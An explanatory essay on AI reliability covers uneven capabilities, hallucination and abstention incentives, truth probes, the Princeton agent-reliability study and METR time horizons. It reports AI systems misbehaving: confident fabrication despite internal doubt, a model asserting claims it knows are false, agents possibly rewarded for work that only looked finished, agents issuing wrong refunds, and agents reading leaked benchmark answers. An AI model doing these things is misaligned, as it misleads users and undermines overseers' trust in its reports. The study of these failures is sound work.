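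The length of a job doesn't help the client much either when predicting whether an agent will succeed. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional and found that the success rate did not fall as the jobs got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. This is good evidence that a fairly recent model, Fable 5, has uneven capabilities, though it succeeded on only 38 projects, so each group had few successes.

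Failures may also be getting harder to spot. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers on older models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human reviewers put it at 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the model is malformed, and the automated judge, like the agents it was grading, was poor at using such software.

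The index also leaves out some kinds of work, including anything that requires conversation with the client or teamwork. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even a system that scored 100% might do worse than people on this work. It overlaps a good deal with the work on which Toner expects AI to lag, so the index probably makes AI's abilities look more even than they are.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has run tests that are closer to office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves. In October the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models. The two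 in the title rank highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

That is a demanding standard at one unusual employer, but it suggests that gaps remain within jobs as well as between them. An agent that does two-thirds of a task may save its user hours, but someone still has to work out what is missing and complete it.

### What shrinking gaps would look like

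Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on all this. The group works at Google DeepMind. For each task *i*, it compares the model's score *x* with the human average *μ* and the human standard deviation *σ*:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

z is 2 if the model is two standard deviations better than the average person, and −1 if it is one worse. The method limits z to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one superhuman result doesn't outweigh all the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. A model with the same z on every task scores 0, however far above or below the average person it is.

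Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 1.99 in competition mathematics and −1.02 in visual puzzles, so J is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is at 2.29 and 0.47, and J falls to 0.91. The newer model improved at both tasks, but much more at the one where it had been weak. Two tasks are too few to show that Gemini's capabilities as a whole became more even.

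The cut-off could also mislead. Suppose a model is ten standard deviations above people at one task and two above at another. With the cut-off at 3, J is 0.5, and it would fall to 0 if the second score rose to 3, even if the first had meanwhile risen to 20. This matters a lot to someone who worries about sudden superhuman ability in, say, hacking, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where AI is worse than people.

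A more serious problem for the debate about reliability is that J compares whole tasks, so a model could have a low J and still fail whenever someone adds an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. It would take several kinds of data to show that the gaps are closing in the sense the critics mean.

The most useful evidence would be separate results for each kind of work, from the same projects and set-up, over several generations of models, because a single percentage for each model cannot show whether the gaps are closing. A rise in the Remote Labor Index from 41% to 70% would mean capabilities were becoming more even if the worst categories rose from almost nothing to 50%, but not if the 70% came from near-perfect audio, images and code while architecture stayed close to zero.

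Researchers would also have to include tasks that nearly everyone can do, because failures on those tasks surprise people most. They would need new versions of the tasks each time, as the Apple templates allow.

None of that would show directly whether failures had become easier to foresee. Testing this would require ordinary users to predict, from the tasks alone, where the model was likely to fail. If their predictions improved from one release to the next, jaggedness would be doing less harm, even if J had not changed.

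## Whether confident fabrication is a lack of knowledge or a lack of honesty

Gaps in odd places would matter less if a model declined to answer when it reached one. In May 2025, for the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

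DeepSeek-V3 evidently didn't know the date. If it also had no way to tell that it didn't know, its answers were a failure of competence. If the model had some internal signal of uncertainty, the failure looks more like misalignment, because the instruction was clear and "I don't know" is easy to write. The Codex paper counts a model as misaligned when it can do what the user wants but doesn't, and in that case the invented dates would qualify.

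### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model may repeat falsehoods in that text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true.

The proof compares writing statements with the easier job of marking them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random but plausible errors, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's own error rate when it writes then obeys

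error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile it sorts wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration by comparing how much of the model's output lies above the threshold with how much of the real text does. Training on text prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its score just by rescaling its probabilities.

Suppose the training text never gives a particular person's birthday, though it nearly always gives a date when it discusses birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, so the model sorts responses wrongly about half the time. The bound is then about 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or over 99%, less δ. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays, but not this birthday, will give a date that is almost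 certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how common such facts are. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

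The birthday argument doesn't explain every fabrication. Books and articles tend to appear on many web pages, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and found one D, so V3's mistake was a lack of ability that a better model could fix.

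The theorem is about models before their later training, so it does not prove that finished products must fabricate. A program that looks up a fixed set of facts, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, makes the same point against the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

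### What a guess is worth

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to because of how models are graded. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might well give it less than a fair answer containing a fabrication. When a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, guessing can only raise a model's score. This may help explain why, in the Nature study of thirty models, the newer ones nearly always answered questions that older ones had often avoided.

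Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* with each question and to take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth +0.6. Several exams for people work this way, including the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

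A later version of the work, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models were not told of any penalty for wrong answers. The scores with penalties are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
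|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini first, though it makes nearly four times as many mistakes.

Human raters may also encourage confident fabrication. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Ryan Greenblatt similarly suspects that training rewarded coding agents for work that looked finished.

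The account shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much fabrication the incentive causes. It is also rather convenient for OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, because outsiders run many of the benchmarks. But a company can use whatever scoring it likes in its own training.

### Signs of unreported doubt

The Nature experiments also contain some of the best evidence that models have uncertainty they could report. In another run, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess because only correct answers earned credit. It then answered almost every question, giving about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. So it had mostly been declining questions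 it would get wrong. Its choice of which questions to answer was still a poor guide to accuracy, since more than half of the answers it gave without the instruction were wrong.

The researchers also tried a simple check on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 per 100 questions to 14, and its right answers from 49 to 42. GPT-5 would therefore not reliably repeat most of its wrong answers, but a user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether the model would repeat it. The other 14 passed because the model gave matching wrong answers, and asking again would probably not expose them.

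Probing studies look for signs of doubt inside the network. As a model reads a sentence, each layer of the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a small classifier called a probe:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Fitting adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the known labels as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on statements left out of the fitting. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used 80% of the statements for fitting and 20% for testing, and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and data set. Even a very simple probe, whose weights are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones, did reasonably well.

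*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from an earlier experiment of this kind that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model couldn't tell true from false. In that experiment, the difference was easy to read in the early to middle layers, but in later layers it either disappeared or took a form that a linear probe cannot read.

The probe alone doesn't fully support that conclusion, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a method that shifts some activations in the "truthful" direction while the model writes, which makes its answers substantially more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

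*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports interventions on the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the rate of false commitments, meaning answers where it should have abstained, fell from 38% at the lowest intervention strength to 15% at three times that strength. The intervention teaches the model no new facts, so the fall must come from a change in its readiness to answer. But at very high strengths the rate went back up to 38%, and in a Gemma model of the same size, tripling the strength lowered it only from 43% to 41%.

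Probes can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if every example used to fit a probe comes from a situation where the model gives the prescribed answer, the probe cannot tell truth from that answer. Ordinary tests miss the problem because their examples come from the same kind of situation. After the researchers mixed the situations and randomised how answers were coded, a probe separated true from false perfectly in the main model's last layer (AUROC 1.000), though it needed more examples, including labelled ones from the other kind of situation. A model may therefore have information that a probe fails to find, and even a successful probe may have picked up something other than truth.

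Probes may also fail to work on new kinds of question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites a paper titled *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. If the direction that separates true from false in geography is at right angles to the one in arithmetic, a probe fitted on geography won't help with arithmetic.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines another possible confusion. A probe meant to detect correct answers may instead detect the model's own judgement of them. This would be a flaw for a user who wants to catch mistakes, but the model's own judgement is what one would want to measure when studying honesty.

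Statements about well-known facts are also an easier case than Kalai's birthday. If the date was never in the training text, the model cannot detect that 3 July is false. At most, it can detect that it has no information about this person. That would be reason enough not to answer, since a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model can therefore lack the knowledge and also fail to report that it has grounds for doubt, and many fabrications probably involve both failures.

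### Whether a model can lie

Ordinary usage supports Gary Marcus's view that language models confabulate but do not really lie, because they have no intentions. A liar has to believe the statement is false and, on most accounts, also has to want someone else to believe it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true "bullshit". That seems to describe the three birthdays better, if a language model can be said to care or not care about anything.

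On the other reading, a system that could flag its doubt but doesn't is dishonest in effect, whatever its intentions. If a bank's software sent customers a letter saying the law requires a certain fee, while the bank's own database recorded that it doesn't, we would call the letter misleading without asking what the software intended. Applying the same standard to a language model would mean checking whether its answer is supported by its internal state or by its other answers to the same question.

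I would not apply the standard equally to every falsehood, and neither do developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert claims "it knows to be false" than its recent models did, if it judges the claims fairly harmless. That is closer to lying than inventing a birthday, though an actor or a press officer also says false things on instruction. At the other extreme, a model that learned a wrong date from a website and gives it every time is simply mistaken. The dispute is about the cases in between, where the model has some sign of doubt but gives a definite answer anyway.

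The readings imply different cures. If models only lack knowledge, larger models and web search should steadily reduce fabrication, although some questions will always be unanswerable. On Marcus's reading, models lack a grasp of truth, and rewarding "I don't know" cannot supply it. A model rewarded this way should decline more often, but not particularly on the questions it would get wrong, and a lasting cure would need a different kind of AI. If models have doubts that they don't report, changing the reward should get them to report those doubts, and they should decline mostly when they would have been wrong.

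*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes close to a direct test. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. The researchers gave 1 for uncertainty as well and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it then declined 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it still attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, whereas declining at random would have left accuracy unchanged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

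That is good evidence for unreported doubt, but Marcus could still point out that most of the retrained model's answers were wrong. Out of 100 PopQA questions, it got about 18 right and 27 wrong. The reward also has a weakness, because a model could earn full marks by declining every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

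Just telling a model about the penalty has less effect. When Kalai and colleagues announced a penalty of 1, GPT-5 adjusted, and its average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the double-check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### How often current models fabricate

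The most useful current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models with difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The benchmark's net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and does not penalise abstention. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

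In the October 2026 version, the lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% of the questions right. Its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, which with its 11% hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

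Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Fable 5.1 is more accurate, scoring 68 to Carbon's 59. But if each wrong answer lost 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. When the models answer rather than decline, about one in 14 of Carbon's answers is wrong, compared with about one in four of Fable's. These are hard questions, so both models should make mistakes less often in everyday use.

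A model with a low rate can also be less useful. Argon has the lowest rate on the list, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Developers' own figures need some care. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra after publishing them. Some of the new figures were better for Astra, and some of those for Anthropic's models were worse. Hallucination rates also depend on the denominator. A model that gets 96 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 2 has fabricated on 2% of all questions, but its hallucination rate is 50% on Artificial Analysis's definition, which counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

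Fabrication has clearly fallen over the past year, at least among the best models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, leading models had net scores only slightly above zero. The best net score has since risen to 54, and this rise probably understates the improvement, because the October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 17% by April 2026, but hallucination rates are harder to compare across the two versions.

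It is less certain whether better grading caused the fall, because companies rarely disclose how they reward abstention in training, but Astra's results suggest it may have. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%. Its accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the change must have come from how it handled questions it could not answer. A new reward for declining to answer would produce that pattern, while more knowledge alone would not.

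Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, by contrast, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to outside sources. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Its score on an ordinary accuracy benchmark would be higher.

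## Whether systems give warning before they fail

A model that answers "I don't know" gives its user a clear warning. Warnings matter more from an agent, which may already have refunded the wrong customer by the time somebody reads its report. In a Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents give such warnings. The study's final version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

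The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has a single correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent works at an airline's customer service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

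The group planned to run every task five times unchanged. It then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions (GPT-4o wrote five versions of each), with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, and with small changes to the data format, such as reordered fields. After each run the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules. From these results the group calculated twelve metrics: four of consistency, three of robustness, three of predictability and two of safety.

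Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. But the overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, which behave very differently.

### The same task, several times

The most important of the consistency metrics is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves a particular task, the score is the average over all tasks of

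(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. An agent that solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and always fails the rest scores 1, because *p*, the share of a task's runs that succeed, is always 1 or 0. An agent that solves every task in four runs out of five has the same 80% accuracy, but its *p* is always 0.8, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

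The February preprint miscalculated this metric. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains that the old formula overestimated the spread between runs and set the resulting negative scores to zero. A task that an agent solved four times in five therefore scored 0 instead of 0.36. Figures from that version are too low, including the 73% for the most consistent model, which Kahn (2026) cited in the Fortune article *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*.

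The corrected formula gives slightly inflated scores. Five attempts can't split evenly between success and failure, so an agent that succeeded purely by chance half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The agent in the example that solves every task four times in five would average about 0.49.

The table compares Claude 3 Haiku with two later OpenAI models on τ-bench, using Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model even in early 2024, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of age.

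| τ-bench, 26 tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Every accuracy figure here is a multiple of 1/78, so these results seem to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the planned five. If so, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five, even though accuracy nearly quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5.

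Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA puts outcome consistency between 0.58 and 0.84. GPT-5.5 scores 0.60. With five runs per task, that score means that two runs of a randomly chosen task will differ about a quarter of the time, with one succeeding and the other failing. The least accurate agent on the list answers 12.9% of the questions correctly but scores 0.84 because it fails so consistently.

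Consistency has improved little on average, as the group says, but Google's models are an exception. According to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.84. The chance that two runs have different outcomes fell from about 17% to 10%, which a user would notice.

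The other consistency metrics concern how an agent gets to its result. Agents chose much the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on GAIA for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their sequence. If an agent sometimes charges the card before checking the stock and sometimes after, an interruption will leave different problems depending on which came first. Resource use also varied a lot. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average, so a budget based on one run could be badly off.

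Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their behavior can vary more.

The group switched off the random choice of tokens where the developer allowed it, so that the model always took the most probable one. Runs still differed, because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and one changed token early on can lead an agent to take different steps. With the usual randomness switched on, agents may well be less consistent than these scores suggest.

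When a question has a correct answer, inconsistent responses can serve as a warning. A user who pays for a second run can compare the two responses. A similar double-check in the Nature experiments caught most of GPT-5's wrong answers. Comparing runs doesn't help with an action such as a refund, which the agent should issue only once.

### Confidence that does not pick out the failures

Calibration improved more than any other predictability measure. To measure it, the researchers sort runs into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 on τ-bench, so its confidence was off by an average of 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5's was off by 11 points. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79, up from its predecessor's 0.63, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose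 stated confidence was consistently below its success rate.

Discrimination on GAIA was poor, with scores from 0.57 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash is far more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash and better calibrated overall, but its confidence barely separates its successes from its failures. It scored 0.57, while the older model scored 0.77.

The third predictability metric, the Brier score, combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA, but it would have done better, at 0.84, by giving 79% confidence on every question. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.80, but a constant forecast at its accuracy would have scored 0.77, so its ratings contain some information about individual questions.

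Princeton University's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's accuracy on GAIA as 62.8%, or 372 errors in 1,000 answers, and its discrimination as 0.76. If the confidence ratings follow normal distributions, a user who checked the 200 answers with the lowest confidence would find about 140 of the errors, compared with 74 in a random 200. Checking Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers the same way would find about 54 of its 208 errors, compared with 42 at random.

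| Per 1,000 GAIA answers | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 372 | 208 |
| Found by checking the 200 least confident | 140 | 54 |
| Left in the other 800 | 232 | 154 |

The model with the worse warnings still leaves its user with fewer errors because it makes far fewer overall. Even so, 154 of the 800 unchecked answers are wrong, or almost one in five.

Discrimination on τ-bench has generally improved, as the table of three models suggests, though with only 26 tasks, luck could matter. For most of the 15 models, setting aside the least confident attempts raised accuracy about as much as setting aside random ones. Rabanser and colleagues think the airline benchmark may be easier to judge because the simulated customer reacts, and an unhappy customer is a hint that something has gone wrong, which the open web doesn't provide.

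These tests measured only what an agent reports when asked, which limits what they can show about the critics' claim. The group had good reason to choose this method, since most customers of these models cannot see inside them. But the internal signs of doubt that probing studies have found could support better warnings than the agents gave. The Princeton results show that users weren't getting an adequate warning, but not whether one was possible. The tests also predate newer models, which have become much better at declining factual questions they would get wrong.

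The agent also rates its confidence only after it has finished, which is too late for some purposes. A researcher can throw away a low-confidence answer, but if an airline's agent cancels a booking and then reports that it was 40% sure, the booking is already gone.

### Rewording, broken tools and broken rules

Robustness measures an agent's accuracy under altered conditions as a share of its normal accuracy. Most agents coped well with failing tools and rearranged data, often scoring close to 1. They had more trouble when instructions were reworded without changing the meaning, keeping between 66% and 100% of their accuracy on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%, which would lower its accuracy from about 79% to about 70%.

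A model can recover from a server timeout and then fail when a request is paraphrased. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom the agent has. At the airline desk, a slightly different reading of the request still leads to one of a few permitted actions, while on the web it can start an entirely different search. The near-perfect scores for handling broken tools deserve some caution, because the group tested only a few kinds of fault and no deliberate attempts to make the agent fail.

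Safety, in this study's narrow sense, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the violation is:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of the violations).

The judge scores each run by its worst violation, giving 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in about 50 of 78 runs, with an average severity of 0.7. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five runs, with an average severity of 0.6.

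That is a large improvement, and nearly all of it comes from breaking rules less often. GPT-5.5's violations were on average slightly above medium severity, though five cases are too few to establish much. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. The judge, GPT-4o, is older and weaker than most of the agents it assessed, so it may have missed subtler violations.

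### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability separately from accuracy would be unnecessary for an agent that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. They compare this to fairness, where a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more of them for one group than for another. But they argue that this applies only to a perfect agent. Agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as the models improve.

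The last part of the reply is weaker than the rest. If a company uses an agent to process invoices, those invoices do not get harder when someone publishes a harder benchmark. Once the agent's accuracy on them reaches 99.99%, the company has little reason to care how the few remaining errors are distributed. The reply applies better to the many people who give each new model more ambitious jobs.

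In the post announcing the work, Rabanser and colleagues also considered whether reliability is improving slowly only by comparison with accuracy. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't believe the trend will stay linear, because they expect each step, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, to be about as hard as the one before.

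The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. It used two benchmarks and tested each with only one set of software around the model, and different software could change the results. Other researchers might choose different metrics, although the group settled on its list before running the experiments so that its expectations could not influence the choice. Consistency is a drawback in some jobs, such as brainstorming. None of the metrics would detect that a dependable agent had the wrong goal.

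The audit for the final version found that some agents had been able to access the GAIA answers, either in a file that the test software left accessible to them or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Princeton University has since blocked the routes it found.

### What a ten-hour horizon implies

The best-known measure of progress in agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, however long the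 agent needs.

Half the time is no use to someone who wants to leave the agent alone. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked what the same data imply about higher success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that a very simple model fitted METR's results quite well. For every minute that the task would take a person, the agent has the same small chance of failing for good. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

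P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. To find the length of task that an agent completes with probability *q*, one solves for *t*:

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

For a ten-hour horizon, this gives about 3.2 hours at 80% reliability, an hour and a half at 90%, nine minutes at 99% and 52 seconds at 99.9%. An agent capable of more than a day's work can therefore be dependable only on short tasks.

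If the chance of failure per minute never changes, as the model assumes, an agent that has completed nine hours of a ten-hour task is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. Its user therefore can't tell from its progress whether it is about to fail.

One reason to expect something like this is that small risks compound over many steps, as in the hundred-step task. Kahn describes a chain of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%, which together were right only 74% of the time, the product of the three figures. Multiplying the figures assumes that the tools fail independently, but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the three tools always failed on the same patients, the chain would be right 85% of the time, as often as its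 least accurate tool.

Ord observed that people's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant risk of failure would imply, possibly because people are better than agents at recovering from mistakes.

### How well the model fits newer agents

METR also publishes the task length at which each agent succeeds 80% of the time, which makes the model easy to check. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be a little under a third of the 50% horizon.

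| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant-risk model | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (late 2025) | 2 h 42 min | 52 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |

A constant risk of failure fit the results decently for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and poorly for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had by far the longest 50% horizon of the three models, but a shorter 80% horizon than the third, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed this to a flatter curve, as Opus 4.5 did particularly well on the longer tasks. It failed more of the short tasks and solved more of the long ones than it would have under a constant risk.

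Jaggedness would produce that pattern. If a model handles some kinds of task well and others badly, it will fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones, so length will matter less than Ord's model assumes. The overall curve would be flatter even if the risk within each kind of task were constant. METR's curve averages over tasks. As with the two agents with 80% accuracy, that average alone can't show how much of a 50% success rate comes from luck on each task and how much from tasks that the agent always or never solves.

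The flatter curve is bad for users who want dependable agents. Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the kind of curve METR uses, drawn through METR's two published points, gives about seven seconds. Neither figure deserves much trust. A couple of hundred tasks, some of which may contain mistakes, are too few to measure a 1% failure rate, so the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. The 80% figures are much closer to the data, and they already show that the nine-minute estimate for a ten-hour horizon could be far too high.

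By early 2026, the tests were also becoming too easy for the agents. In February, METR initially estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its tasks were nearly too easy to give a precise answer. On Ord's model, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would mean horizons of 4.7 hours at 80% and about 13 minutes at 99%. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so these numbers are more useful for testing Ord's model than for judging what agents can do in December 2026.

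Horizons give a rough way to assess the Princeton group's claim that each further step in reliability is as hard as the last. On Ord's model, raising the success rate on a task of fixed length from 90% to 99% requires a horizon about 10.5 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. The next step, to 99.9%, requires a similar increase. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and nearer every four months late in that period. At those rates, each step takes between one and two years. If the success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's does, each step takes about six doublings, or two to three and a half years.

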